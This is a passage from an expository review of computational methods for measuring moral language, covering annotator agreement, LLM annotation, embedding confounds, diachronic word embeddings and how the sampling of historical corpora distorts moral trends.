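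Programs trained on the annotators' labels match the annotators best. Trager and colleagues list F-scores of 0.80 for a classifier on the Twitter corpus and 0.76 for one on the Reddit corpus. DDR, which uses no labels, got at most about 0.50 on the hurricane tweets. These studies used different texts and label rules, so the exact differences between the scores mean little, but examples of the annotators' decisions very likely help a program imitate them.

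Disagreement among annotators also limits how closely any program's scores can match their labels. If the labels have a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect measure of the underlying quality can't be expected to correlate with them above √0.5, or about 0.71. A program whose correlation is much higher has probably learned something about these particular annotators. *Learning Moral Diversity* does this deliberately by modelling each annotator's perspective separately, so that a program can predict which annotators would see a violation of authority in a tweet, rather than whether the tweet contains one.

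### Can language models replace the annotators?

Recent studies of large language models seem to contradict each other. Trager and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which newer models have since overtaken. Both detected hate speech well, with an F1 of up to 0.836, but their F1 for moral categories was often below 0.35. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), which covers more than 100,000 texts and 250,000 human annotations, finds that leading models of the time performed about as well as the best annotators. The models missed far fewer moral texts than people did but raised slightly more false alarms.

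Both results can be true partly because they use different scores. *Beyond Human Judgment* reports balanced accuracy, which averages the share of moral texts that a program finds and the share of non-moral texts that it correctly leaves unflagged. In a set of 1,000 posts, 20 might be moral, which is close to the rate for Facebook. A program might find 18 of those 20 and wrongly flag 98 of the other 980.

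| | Moral posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 |

Its balanced accuracy is 90%, but its F1 is 0.26 because only 18 of the 116 flagged posts are moral. A researcher who used it to estimate the share of Facebook posts about morality would get a figure nearly six times too high. The two studies also used different texts and annotators, so the choice of score may not explain the whole gap.

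*Beyond Human Judgment* also uses a statistical model that keeps a text's label uncertain when annotators disagree, instead of treating the majority as correct. A program's answer therefore isn't automatically wrong when it matches the minority's. This is a fairer test, but a moral appeal that a program finds and every annotator missed still counts as a false alarm.

A model can also agree with people's verdicts while appealing to different moral grounds. For *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), three people from a pool of five judged each ethical scenario and chose the principles behind their judgment. Language models, including some built mainly for Slovene, answered in the same format. The study uses the majority's answer as a practical reference point rather than as moral truth, and compares the reasons separately. A difference in reasons may not matter for a simple score of good or bad,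 but it does matter if a researcher wants to know whether a newspaper condemned a fraud because it was dishonest or because it hurt people.

### Dictionaries, news and behaviour

The developers of the two crowd-sourced dictionaries tested them on a wider range of material. *The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)* describes tests on article topics, partisan news and the sharing of articles, and reports that the eMFD outperformed earlier approaches in a variety of domains. Malik and colleagues report that their dictionary outperformed earlier ones, including the eMFD, in most of their ten analyses. Two of these researchers, Frederic Hopp and René Weber, had also worked on the eMFD, so they were partly comparing the new dictionary with their own earlier work.

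These comparisons help a researcher choose a dictionary, but they don't show that the best one is good. A list can easily improve on the MFD, which explained at most 2.2% of the variation in people's moral concerns. The comparisons also provide different kinds of evidence. An article about a war will contain care words whoever wrote it, so a match between scores and topics is at most evidence that the scores detect moral relevance. Differences between partisan outlets are as ambiguous as differences between churches.

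Sharing is more interesting because people do it without being asked about morality. Kennedy and colleagues mention two other findings of this kind. Brady and colleagues found in 2017 that people shared moral messages on Twitter more than other messages, and Mooijman and colleagues found in 2018 that moral tweets preceded an escalation of violence at a protest. Moral scores wouldn't forecast anything if they were only noise, but these findings concern how much moral language people used, not whether it was favourable or unfavourable. Angry or frightening words might spread just as well without any moral content, so a link with sharing doesn't show which property of the words people responded to.

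### Why does a distance need separate evidence?

*The Proxy Presumption* argues that researchers often give a distance in embedding space the name of a social concept without showing that it measures the concept. The argument starts from a simple model in which every text results from a target *c*, such as moral valence, and a set of other factors **z**, such as topic, style and length. An embedding contains both. If we write the embedding of each text as its target followed by its other factors, the cosine between two texts is

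cos = (c₁c₂ + **z₁** · **z₂**) / (√(c₁² + |**z₁**|²) × √(c₂² + |**z₂**|²))

Suppose one text praises a politician (c₁ = 1), another condemns him (c₂ = −1), and the only other factor is topic, which is 5 for both. Their cosine similarity is (−1 + 25) / 26, or 0.92. The texts have opposite moral valence but look nearly identical by this measure, even though the embedding keeps valence and topic perfectly separate.

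The paper also claims that, without further information, a program can't be expected to separate them at all. Its proof uses a rotation. Let *c* be moral valence and *z* be formality, and assume that they are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. A scatterplot of many texts is then a round cloud. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

c′ = (c + z) / √2  and  z′ = (c − z) / √2

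The cloud looks the same as before. Both pairs of axes describe the texts equally well, so fitting the texts alone does not favour the original pair. But c′ mixes favourability with formality. A formal text with c = 1 and z = 1 gets a c′ of 1.41, and a casual text with c = 1 and z = −1 gets zero, although both are equally favourable.

The proof works only if the factors are independent, their distribution is unchanged by rotation, and the program learns without labels or other outside information. Real topics and styles may not meet the first two conditions. Even when all three hold, the rotation loses no information, since (c′ + z′) / √2 equals *c*. The proof shows that a researcher can't know in advance which direction is moral valence, but this doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that every score from an embedding is a mixture.

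Moral measures use outside information, because someone chooses the seed words or labels the texts. These examples should differ only in moral valence. If all the virtue words are formal and all the vice words are casual, the line between them will reflect formality. In practice, pleasantness is a more likely confound than formality.

*The Proxy Presumption* recommends checking how well other factors, such as topic, length and style, predict a score, and then whether the score still helps predict human labels once those factors are known. The researchers tried this with a gratitude score, using online comments that people had labeled for emotion. Topic alone explained 78% of the variation in the score, while length and style explained about 2%. Adding the score to the other factors raised the chance that a grateful comment ranked above an ungrateful one from 96.6% to 98.3%. The 78% is high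 but hard to interpret, because the topic measure came from the words of the comments. In a comment such as "Thank you!", the same words reveal the topic and express the gratitude.

The paper also suggests rewriting each text to remove only the target, then subtracting the new score from the old one. For the sentence about counterfeit medication, the rewritten version might say that the guard sold genuine medication to the same patients at a fair price. The difference in scores can't come from illness, guards or medicine. However, the rewritten sentence is also more pleasant, so the difference could partly reflect pleasantness.

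### What did the audit find in the Twitter corpus?

The paper reviews 17 studies, including the one that introduced the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus. It gives each study full, partial or no credit for each of seven kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | Twitter corpus | All 17 studies (full / partial / none) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear definition of the concept | Full | 10 / 7 / 0 |
| Check of the content | Full | 6 / 11 / 0 |
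| Reliability | Full | 11 / 4 / 2 |
| Convergent validity | Partial | 1 / 12 / 4 |
| Discriminant validity | Partial | 0 / 11 / 6 |
| Predictive validity | None | 1 / 3 / 13 |
| Control of other factors | None | 0 / 14 / 3 |

The audit gives the Twitter corpus full credit for taking its categories from an established theory, training its annotators with written guidelines, and reporting chance-corrected agreement. But its developers didn't compare the labels with an independent measure of moral foundations, use them to predict anything outside the corpus, or test whether they also depend on topic or style. The audit gives full credit for reliability to any study that reports a suitable figure, whether or not its annotators agreed closely.

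The audit covers only what the studies reported, so it may miss unpublished checks. It also gives no figure for agreement between coders on its own ratings, although this is one of its criteria for the studies it reviews. It recommends that future audits use independent raters. Some of its criteria suit a finished measure better than a labelled corpus, since the developers of a corpus can reasonably leave it to others to test whether the labels help forecast protests.

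The lack of a test for topic is more serious, because classifiers learn from these labels. If annotators found subversion mostly in tweets about the Baltimore protests, a classifier could score well by treating the word "Baltimore" as a sign of subversion, and a test on more tweets from the same corpus would not reveal the mistake.

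## What do historical texts show about changing moral sentiment?

Researchers can't survey people from 1850 or ask them to rate texts, so they have to infer the moral attitudes of the period from what people published. Some researchers count moral words year by year. Others build a separate embedding for each decade and compare a word such as "slavery" across them. Surveys and ratings exist only for recent decades, so the estimates for the earliest periods are the hardest to check.

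### Moral words in a century of books

Kesebir and Kesebir (2012), in *The cultural salience of moral character and virtue declined in twentieth century America*, tracked moral vocabulary in American books. They predicted a decline because American culture had become more individualistic. General terms such as "virtue", "decency" and "conscience" did become rarer, as did 37 of 50 words for particular virtues, such as honesty and kindness. Use of "bravery" fell by 65%, "gratitude" by 58% and "humbleness" by 55%, according to Christianity Today's *The De-moralization of American Culture*, which takes its figures from an article by David Brooks.

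The researchers concluded that people think, talk and write about morality less than they used to. Motherboard's *America's Books Are Less Moral, But Is America?* (2012) questioned whether this shows anything about how Americans behave. Even the claim about thinking is doubtful, because a novelist can describe a brave rescue without using the word "bravery", and a writer who avoids "humbleness" may prefer "humility".

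Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam, in *Twentieth century morality* (2019), found a more complicated pattern in English-language books from 1900 to 2007. They divided 304 words and stems from the MFD into six sets: one for each foundation and one for general morality. They calculated each word's share of all the words printed each year, then scaled these shares so that the word's highest was 100. Finally, they averaged the scaled values in each set for each year.

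| Set of words | Curve from 1900 to 2007 |
|---|---|
| General morality | Steep fall until about 1980, then a steep rise |
| Sanctity | Much the same as general morality |
| Care | Gentle fall until about 1960, with rises around the world wars, then a steep rise from about 1980 |
| Loyalty | Fairly steady rise |
| Authority | Fall until about 1950, rise to the late 1960s, then another fall |
| Fairness | Nearly flat, with a fall from the late 1970s |

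The fall in general moral words before 1980 agrees with Kesebir and Kesebir's earlier study, which did not report the later rise because it looked only for overall rises or falls, and only in positive words. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that the later rise may reflect the revival of social conservatism under Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, but they warn that such historical interpretations are speculative. With six curves and a century of events, some turning points will coincide with an event by chance.

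Rescaling each word to its own peak gives rare words as much influence as common ones. Suppose one moral word falls from 1,000 uses per million words to 900, and another rises from 1 to 2. On the rescaled measure, the common word goes from 100 to 90 and the rare one from 50 to 100, so the average rises from 75 to 95. Yet their combined use has fallen from 1,001 to 902 per million. Wheeler and colleagues' curves therefore show how the average word on the list changed, which can differ from how the amount of moral language in books changed.

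The fairness curve may not mean much. If the words in a set all reflect one underlying concern, two random halves of the set should rise and fall together. They did for the other five sets, with reliabilities of at least 0.90, but the reliability for fairness was −0.82, meaning the halves tended to move in opposite directions. Wheeler and colleagues accept that this makes the fairness curve risky to interpret.

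The main curves add praise and condemnation together, which can hide changes in moral valence. The steady rise in loyalty words combines two different trends. Virtue words such as "family", "group" and "nation" rose steeply until about 1970 and then declined somewhat, while vice entries such as "enem*", "immigra*" and "terroris*" were flat or falling until the mid-1960s and then rose steeply. The rise in authority words before the late 1960s was strongest for vice entries, such as "disobe*" and "rebel*".

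Even the separate curves are only weak evidence about the moral valence of what people published, though they are evidence about its moral relevance. A book that celebrates a rebel and a book that condemns one both add to the count for "rebel", so the count doesn't show what the writers thought. Similarly, the rises in care words around the world wars show that people wrote about war and suffering, which they would have done whatever their moral views.

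### Comparing a word with its earlier self

To find out whether writers came to see slavery as worse, a researcher needs to look at the words around "slavery" in each period. Researchers can do this with diachronic embeddings, which are separate sets of word vectors trained on the text of each decade. Many studies use ready-made vectors from HistWords, a project by William Hamilton and colleagues that covers two centuries of English books.

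A word's vector from the 1850s isn't directly comparable with its vector from the 1860s. Training starts from random numbers and depends only on how words lie relative to each other, so two spaces can have the same structure but face in different directions. Researchers solve this by rotating one space until most of its words lie as close as possible to their positions in the next. If W(t) is a table with one row for each word's vector in decade t, the best rotation is

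R = the Q that minimises ‖W(t)Q − W(t+1)‖, subject to QᵀQ = I

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all the squared differences. The condition QᵀQ = I allows Q to rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it. Finding the best Q under this condition is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Singular value decomposition splits W(t)ᵀW(t+1) into three factors, UΣVᵀ, and the solution is R = UVᵀ.

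In this example with invented vectors, "theft" and "mercy" stand for the thousands of words whose use hardly changed.

| Word | 1850s | 1850s after rotation | 1860s |
|---|---|---|---|
| theft | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| mercy | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| slavery | (0.60, 0.80) | (−0.80, 0.60) | (−0.28, 0.96) |

Rotating one period's embeddings by 90 degrees makes the vectors for "theft" and "mercy" match exactly across the two periods. The vectors for "slavery" still differ, which reflects a real change in use, since the word's cosine with "theft" rose from 0.60 to 0.96.

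But we could have calculated both cosines without the rotation, because rotating a decade's vectors leaves the distances and angles between them unchanged. Alignment matters only when a researcher compares vectors from different decades, for example by measuring "slavery" in 1850 against the modern position of "cruelty". A researcher who recalculates the centroids for each decade doesn't need alignment, but then the positions of the seed words can shift too. *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* studies how the meanings of moral words themselves change, which would affect either approach.

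### Three tiers and one formula

Xie and colleagues used diachronic embeddings to give each word three scores per decade. The first measures moral relevance by comparing the word with the centroids of the MFD's moral words and a set of neutral words. The second compares it with the centroids of virtue and vice. The third uses ten centroids, one for the virtue side and one for the vice side of each foundation.

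The same formula serves for all three tiers. If d(*w*, *c*) is the straight-line distance from a word *w* to the centroid of category *c*, then

p(*c* | *w*) = exp(−d(*w*, *c*)) / Σ exp(−d(*w*, *k*))

where the sum runs over all the categories *k* in that tier. Suppose a word lies at a distance of 1.0 from the virtue centroid and 1.4 from the vice centroid. Its probability of virtue is e^(−1.0) / (e^(−1.0) + e^(−1.4)), or about 0.60.

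With two categories, the probability depends only on the difference between the distances, so 11.0 and 11.4 would also give 0.60. The probability also depends on the scale of the vectors. Doubling the length of every vector would change the distances to 2.0 and 2.8 and raise the probability to 0.69, although nothing about the word had changed. A score of 0.60 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of people approved of something, or that the program is right 60% of the time. The scale doesn't affect which side of 0.5 a word falls on or whether its score rises or falls.

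Their first check tested the model on dictionary words. With Google Books embeddings, its accuracy was 0.84 for relevance, 0.90 for direction, and only 0.59 for the ten categories. That last figure is far better than guessing, which would be right about one time in ten, but it is too low to put much trust in a single word's category. If mistakes in relevance and category were independent, the model would get both right for a moral word only about half the time. The words in the test are also unusually clear cases, because the dictionary's compilers chose them as good examples of their categories.

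The correlations of 0.43 and 0.38 with pleasantness ratings were a second check, though pleasantness is a questionable measure of morality. For the third, Xie and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey that asked people about eight topics. Respondents could call each topic morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue, so their answers provide a comparison for both relevance and direction. This is the most relevant check because it concerns people's moral views of actual practices. But with only eight topics, a correlation has to be above about 0.7 to meet the usual standard of statistical significance, and a single unusual topic can change it a great deal.

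All three checks use modern embeddings or modern people. They can show that the method works for 1990s language, but applying it to the 1820s requires assuming that it works equally well there.

### Slavery, democracy and less obvious cases

The two best-known curves, for "slavery" and "democracy", have the expected shapes. The score for "slavery" declines over the period, with a drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War. The score for "democracy" moves toward virtue as more Western countries adopted democratic government, and its association with fairness grows in the third tier.

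If these curves had gone the other way, that would have been strong evidence against the method. But the drop in the 1860s has at least two possible explanations. Writers may have condemned slavery more, or they may have mentioned it more often in accounts of rebellion and killing, which would move its vector toward vice even in a book that defended it. Both probably happened, and we can't tell from the curve how much each contributed.

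Xie and colleagues also searched a large vocabulary automatically for the words whose scores had changed most. This can reveal changes that no historian thought to look for, and it guards against choosing only examples that work. The lists include some odd entries alongside plausible ones. A program that fits a trend to each of 10,000 words and keeps the ten steepest will favour both words with real changes and words with noisy vectors, such as a surname that belonged to different people in different decades. Someone who knows the period has to read the passages before treating an entry as a discovery.

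They also found that abstract concepts gained moral relevance faster than concrete ones, in a regression that controlled for word frequency and length. This is plausible, since people argue more about the morality of concepts like equality than of objects like tables. We would also expect this result if the neutral seed words were more concrete than the moral ones, because the line between the two centroids would then partly measure abstractness.

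An experiment with the Moral Choice Machine shows that moral scores from historical texts can be badly wrong. Schramowski and colleagues (2020) trained the machine on books from different centuries and ranked the same actions each time, with 1 as the most favourable rank.

| Action | Books 1510–1699 | Books 1700–1799 | Books 1800–1899 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Become a good parent | 26 | 75 | 3 |
| Go to church | 110 | 73 | 57 |
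| Steal money | 103 | 104 | 112 |
| Kill people | 75 | 98 | 122 |
| Divorce my wife | 47 | 28 | 123 |

The nineteenth-century column looks sensible, but in the oldest books killing people ranks well above going to church, and in the eighteenth-century books divorcing one's wife ranks above becoming a good parent. No historian would believe either ranking. A score can show a smooth trend because the model works better on recent text than on old text. The rank for killing gets steadily worse, for example, so someone who looked only at that row might report that people had come to disapprove of killing more and more.

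### Has moral concern widened?

Some philosophers and psychologists describe moral progress as an expanding circle, in which people come to care about strangers and animals as well as their families. Leach, Kitchin and Sutton (2023), in *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment*, looked for this expansion in books from the 1830s to the 1990s. They chose 84 words, 14 in each of six groups: family, ingroup ("ally", "neighbour"), marginalized people ("pauper", "disabled"), outgroup ("invader", "stranger"), animals, and the environment.

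For each word they calculated a score in every decade:

score(*w*) = average cosine with concern words − average cosine with indifference words

The 18 concern words include "care", "compassion" and "help", and the 11 indifference words include "apathy", "disregard" and "neglected". If "sister" had an average cosine of 0.30 with the first list and 0.18 with the second, its score would be 0.12. The scores were then standardised within each decade's model.

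Overall, the scores rose slightly over time (a coefficient of 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.18). The increase was about as large for words with high scores as for words with low ones, which suggests that concern grew in general instead of spreading outward from the family. But scores for marginalized people rose more than those for family and ingroup, as the idea of an expanding circle predicts. Leach and colleagues conclude that both accounts are partly right. They also found no clear evidence that the rise sped up.

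The trend was small compared with the differences between groups. Averaged over the whole period, family words scored 1.48, animals 0.62, marginalized people 0.29, the environment 0.26, and outgroups −0.49. This order is mostly reasonable and supports the measure, although animals score higher than marginalized people.

Language about the 84 words also became more positive, so Leach and colleagues controlled for how much closer each word was to words such as "happy" and "rainbow" than to words such as "vomit" and "prison". This reduced the trend in concern only from 0.12 to 0.09. The trend also remained after they controlled for how often people mentioned each word, and a shorter list gave a similar trend in fiction and in a collection of American texts balanced by genre. These checks are more extensive than most historical studies of moral language report, and they make it less likely that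 cheerful language or scientific books alone explain the trend.

The word lists are a bigger problem. One of the concern words is "concerning", which in older books often just means "about", as in a treatise concerning rivers. And a reformer who protests that society has "neglected" its paupers moves "pauper" toward an indifference word, so the measure records less concern even though the reformer is expressing strong concern. This second problem would hide moral progress instead of exaggerating it, so the trend may be larger than it appears.

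Scores rose for a mixed collection of words that includes relatives, sharks, invaders and beaches. Nearly everything could have gained moral concern, but the same pattern would appear if writers had begun to use words like "help" and "concern" more often, whatever the subject. A further control would help to separate these explanations, because the list contains no words for things that hardly anyone thinks deserve compassion, such as "hammer" or "gravel". If scores for those words rose too, the general rise would be weak evidence of moral change, but the extra rise for marginalized people would still need an explanation.

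### Finding the articles behind a change

Plotting a score over time shows when it changed but not which texts changed it. *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change* (Ramezani, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) presents a five-step method for tracing a change in how news articles portray a person or country back to particular articles.

1. Collect each month's articles that mention the person, and keep only the sentences that do.
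2. Remove the person's name, function words such as "the", and any word that Xie and colleagues' model classifies as morally irrelevant.
3. Average the vectors of the remaining words and use the same model to score each article. The average over all the articles is the score for the month.
4. Look for months at which the score shifts more than it does in randomly altered versions of the series.
5. Sort the articles into topics, based on which words tend to occur together. Then recalculate the later score with each topic removed in turn.

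For each topic *o*, the program calculates

ΔS(*o*) = |score after the change without *o* − score before the change|

and picks the topic with the smallest result. Suppose a politician's score falls from 0.60 to 0.48. Without the articles about a scandal it would have been 0.58, and without those about the budget it would have been 0.47. The differences from the original score are 0.02 and 0.13, so the program attributes the fall to the scandal.

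In the *New York Times*, the score for Bill Clinton fell between December 1997 and March 1998. The program traced the fall to a topic whose main words included "lawyer", "Starr", "Lewinsky" and "Jones", which clearly refers to the scandal over his relationship with Monica Lewinsky. It also found matching topics for the other events the researchers had chosen, including the Gulf War and the invasion of Iraq. A standard statistical method for finding influential data points chose articles that affected the scores about as much as the program's did, but their headlines had less in common.

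These are good results for finding topics, but the researchers already knew what to find. Almost any method that groups articles about Clinton from early 1998 will produce a Lewinsky topic. It is harder to establish whether the change in the score reflects a moral judgment of the person. The score for George H. W. Bush fell between July 1990 and February 1991, and the program linked this to Iraq and Saddam Hussein. A sentence like "Bush condemned the brutal invasion" would lower his score, because the program removes his name and averages what is left.

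The same thing seems to have happened in news about COVID-19. The score for Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, fell in April 2020, but the topic behind the fall included "death", "epicenter" and "lockdown", which describe events in his state rather than reporters' opinions of him.

As a partial check against human judgment, Ramezani and colleagues scored 53 frequently mentioned names and concepts from the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus under different topics and compared the scores with the annotators' labels. The correlation was 0.81 for direction but only 0.31 for relevance. Ignoring the topic reduced these to 0.64 and 0.10, so attitudes toward the same name differ between topics, and the method detects some of the difference. They make only minimal claims about causes, since a topic in the news can at most be a proxy for the events that changed people's minds.

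### Estimating what words once brought to mind

A newer system, HistMoral, replaces closeness to a centroid with estimates of what people would have associated with a word. Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2026), in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, start from the same word-association data as the Moral Association Graph and measure relevance in much the same way, but add a score for direction. If people give T responses to a word, and M of them are moral terms, of which P are positive and N are negative, then

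relevance = M / T  and  polarity = (P − N) / (2T) + 1/2

Suppose "smoking" gets 100 responses, of which 5 are morally positive and 25 are morally negative. Its relevance is 0.30 and its polarity is 0.40. If another word also gets 100 responses, but only 10 are moral and all of those are negative, its polarity is 0.45. The second word gets a less negative score even though all its moral associations are negative, because dividing by all the responses makes polarity depend on relevance as well as direction.

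Because nobody collected word associations in the 1850s, HistMoral learns to predict the modern scores from text of the 2000s, using BERT vectors and a network linking words that occur next to each other. It then predicts scores from American texts of earlier decades. For modern words left out of training, its predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.67 for relevance and 0.68 for polarity.

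The method, applied to more than 20,000 concepts, shows that diseases have become more morally relevant since the 1850s and supernatural beings less so. Countries and groups have higher moral relevance and more negative polarity in wartime than in peacetime, though both differences are small. "Axis" peaks in the 1940s and again in the 2000s, perhaps because of George W. Bush's phrase "axis of evil". Losing sides have more negative polarity than winners. Since the texts are American, this may partly reflect how Americans wrote about countries they had defeated.

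The result for diseases is ambiguous. Ramezani and colleagues treat it as evidence for the method, because earlier research has found that people moralise illness. But "health" is a moral word in the dictionary HistMoral builds on, so a disease might score high even if no one blamed the patients.

They also took more care over general valence than most earlier studies. Valence had a correlation of 0.45 with moral polarity across all the concepts, and diseases remained more relevant and more negative than other concepts of similar valence. However, pleasantness had already affected the list of moral terms, because the researchers had moved virtue words with low pleasantness ratings, such as "war", to the negative side and vice words with high ratings to the positive side. This corrects some strange entries, but it also means that an unpleasant virtue can no longer count as a virtue.

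The historical scores also depend on the assumption that the patterns which predict moral associations in the 2000s predicted them in the 1850s. BERT, too, learned from modern text, so its vector for a sentence from 1855 depends partly on how people write now. A low score for "slavery" in that decade could therefore come partly from modern disapproval.

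## Do historical curves record changes in morals, in words or in the books sampled?

A word's score may move toward vice over two centuries because writers came to disapprove of what the word names. It can also move because the word took on a new meaning, different kinds of books entered the collection, or the early vectors were less accurate than the later ones, and researchers can check for each of these last three causes.

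- *A new meaning* affects one word. Other names for the same thing should keep their scores, and passages from the two periods should turn out to be about different things.
- *A change in the sample* should matter less when researchers compare only books of the same kind, such as novels with novels.
- *Noise* should change when they retrain the embeddings on a different selection of texts from the same decades.

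A trend that passes all these checks is probably a change in attitude.

### Measuring the past with present-day words

Historical studies define morality with word lists that psychologists compiled recently. Xie and colleagues took their virtues and vices from the original MFD, so their score for "slavery" in 1820 depends on which words researchers in 2009 classed as virtues and vices. This method is reasonable for judging the past by our standards, but it assumes that the listed words have kept their meanings.

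They checked part of this assumption by repeating their test on dictionary words with the embeddings of every decade since 1800. On average, the model classified 82% of words correctly for relevance and 89% for direction, and accuracy typically varied by a percentage point or two between decades. Even in the oldest books, therefore, most of the listed virtues resembled each other more than they resembled the vices. These results give more reason to trust the method on text from the 1820s than tests on 1990s language alone would.

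Individual words may still have changed in meaning despite the average of 89%. For example, the MFD lists "discriminat*" as a vice of fairness, so "a discriminating reader" in a book from 1900 counts as a sign of unfairness.

### How words became moral

For *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*, published in 2024, Aida Ramezani and colleagues studied how such words acquired their moral meanings. They used 1,930 words from MFD 2.0 and 1,722 others from the Historical Thesaurus of English, which sorts the vocabulary of the past 1,300 years by meaning. They scored each word's moral relevance in every decade from the 1800s to the 1990s with the formula that Xie and colleagues used, based on its distances from the centroid of the MFD 2.0 words and the centroid of 1,200 neutral words. Both centroids stay at their 1990s positions, so the score, p, measures how close a word was to what counts as moral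 now. The overall change for a word *w* is

M(*w*) = (p in the 1990s − p in the 1800s) / p in the 1800s

The formula for M divides the change in a word's score by its starting score, so a rise from 0.40 to 0.60 gives an M of 0.50, but an equal rise from 0.60 to 0.80 gives only 0.33.

The researchers found 396 "changing" words in MFD 2.0 and 442 in the thesaurus, along with 290 and 302 "stable" ones. The stable words had higher scores in the 1800s, which suggests they had already become moral by then, although the formula also makes this result more likely. Both lists consist of words that are moral today, so the study can't show which words lost their moral meaning, or whether English gained more moral words than it lost.

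For each changing word, the researchers found the decade when its relevance shifted most clearly and compared its 100 nearest neighbours before and after. The neighbours tended to become more abstract. "Worth", for instance, had currencies such as "rubles" and "taels" as neighbours in the 1900s, and words such as "treasure" and "dignity" by the 1950s. The drop in concreteness was much larger at these points than at randomly chosen decades, and it ran against the general tendency of English words to become more concrete.

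The neutral words may account for part of the drop, as with the earlier finding about abstract concepts. If the neutral words are more concrete than the moral words, any word that moves away from them will tend to gain abstract neighbours. The comparison with random decades doesn't remove this problem, because the change points are by definition decades in which a word moved away from the neutral words.

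Better evidence comes from a database of metaphors that lexicographers compiled without embeddings. In 242 of the 273 metaphorical links that involve morality, words from another domain acquired a moral meaning. In the other 31, moral words acquired a meaning in another domain, as "virgin" did in "virgin land". The domains that supplied moral meanings were usually more concrete than morality, so a shift from concrete to moral meanings is well supported even if estimates of its size from embeddings are too large.

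The researchers also tested whether general valence, rather than concreteness, could explain the changes. They report that concreteness was the more robust explanation. They found no substantial evidence that words gained pleasant associations as they became moral, but words for vices did seem to gain unpleasant ones. A word that is coming to name a vice can therefore move toward vice on a curve even if nobody's opinions have changed.

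### New meaning or new attitude?

A historical curve for "discrimination" would record a change in the word's meaning. Two hundred years ago the word meant telling things apart, and a person of discrimination had good judgment. It now usually means treating people unjustly, and some of the first records of its use for racial injustice date from the 1860s. A curve that moved from praise to condemnation would track the word correctly, but it would not mean that people had come to disapprove of good judgment. It also would not show when people began to object to unjust treatment, because a writer who objected to it in 1800 used other words.

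"Gay" could mislead similarly. It meant something like "high-spirited" in the 1800s and came to refer to homosexuality in the 1930s. Xie and colleagues find the word morally irrelevant until the modern period and attribute the later change to its new meaning. Someone who read the curve as a history of attitudes to homosexuality would conclude that Victorian writers had no moral view of it, when many condemned it under other names.

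Some of the words that changed most in their automatic search may be similar cases. "Wage" has the steepest rise toward virtue, and its category changes from subversion to fairness. In older books the singular probably occurred mostly in phrases like "wage war", because workers' pay was usually called "wages". Modern books also discuss the minimum wage. The search covered only words that can be nouns, but the vectors don't separate the noun from the verb. "Propaganda", which has the steepest fall, is harder to classify. It once referred mainly to spreading religious faith, and its meaning and reputation changed together, so the fall may include some real disapproval.

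To study attitudes toward something over time, a researcher has to find out what writers called it in each period and score all of those names, not just one word. A historical thesaurus can supply the names, but someone still has to check that they referred to the same thing.

### Which books are in the sample?

Many of these curves come from Google Books, whose contents changed along with the language. In *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) looked for the words and symbols that contributed most to the differences between decades. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, the two largest contributors were the opening and closing parentheses. "Percent", "data", "model" and capitalized "Figure" also became more common.

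Pechenick and colleagues conclude that academic writing made up a growing part of the Google Books collection throughout the twentieth century. Even the first version of the fiction set contained so much medical literature that "patients" was among the words that rose most. Only the second version, from 2012, largely avoided the problem.

A society can appear to lose interest in morality because the collection of books being measured contains more scientific writing. Suppose moral words make up 0.10% of general writing and 0.01% of scientific writing, and neither figure changes. If science grows from 10% to 40% of the collection, the overall share of moral words falls from 0.091% to 0.064%, a decline of 30%. The studies by Kesebir and Kesebir and by Wheeler and colleagues both used Google Books, so growth in scientific writing could explain part of the fall they found before 1980.

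The rise after 1980 is harder to explain this way, because the share of scientific writing was still growing. Another change in the sample could have contributed, at least at the end of the curve. Hamilton and colleagues, who built HistWords, discarded Google's data for the 2000s because the sampling method had changed (*Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, 2016).

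Embeddings have a related problem, since a word's vector reflects all the contexts where the word occurs. If temperance pamphlets condemn drunkenness and medical journals describe it neutrally, adding more journals will make "drunkenness" look less wicked even though no writer has changed their mind.

Google Books also contains roughly one copy of each book, however many people read it. Xie and colleagues mention *Uncle Tom's Cabin* as central to the anti-slavery movement, but apart from reprints, the novel has no more influence on the vectors than a forgotten one of the same length. Prolific authors have more influence. Upton Sinclair published 11 novels about a character called Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953, and "Lanny" was more common than "Hitler" in the fiction set for most of the Second World War.

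The Corpus of Historical American English (COHA) balances its texts by genre, which avoids some of these problems. Fiction makes up 48% to 55% of every decade, according to *A fully data-driven method to identify (correlated) changes in diachronic corpora* (2015). *Losing My Composure* (2026) explains that newspapers, magazines and other non-fiction contribute roughly equal shares of the rest. But plays range from none of a decade's texts to about a tenth, and the texts from 1990 onward come from a different corpus.

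The main drawback of this balance is the collection's small size. *Word Embeddings* (2020) lists only 1.1 million words of COHA text for the 1810s and 15 million for the 1840s. Google's English collection is about 2,000 times larger overall. Xie and colleagues correctly classified the direction of 80% of dictionary words in the 1990s with COHA and 90% with Google Books. With COHA, some moral categories also had no usable seed words in the earliest decades. They therefore used Google Books for the slavery curve. The growth in moral concern that Leach and colleagues reported also appeared in a balanced collection.

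### How much does a vector change by chance?

In *Outta Control* (2017), Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman tested three proposed laws about which words change meaning fastest. One, from Hamilton and colleagues, was that common words change more slowly than rare ones. The experiment is also a chapter of Dubossarsky's thesis, *Semantic change at large* (2018).

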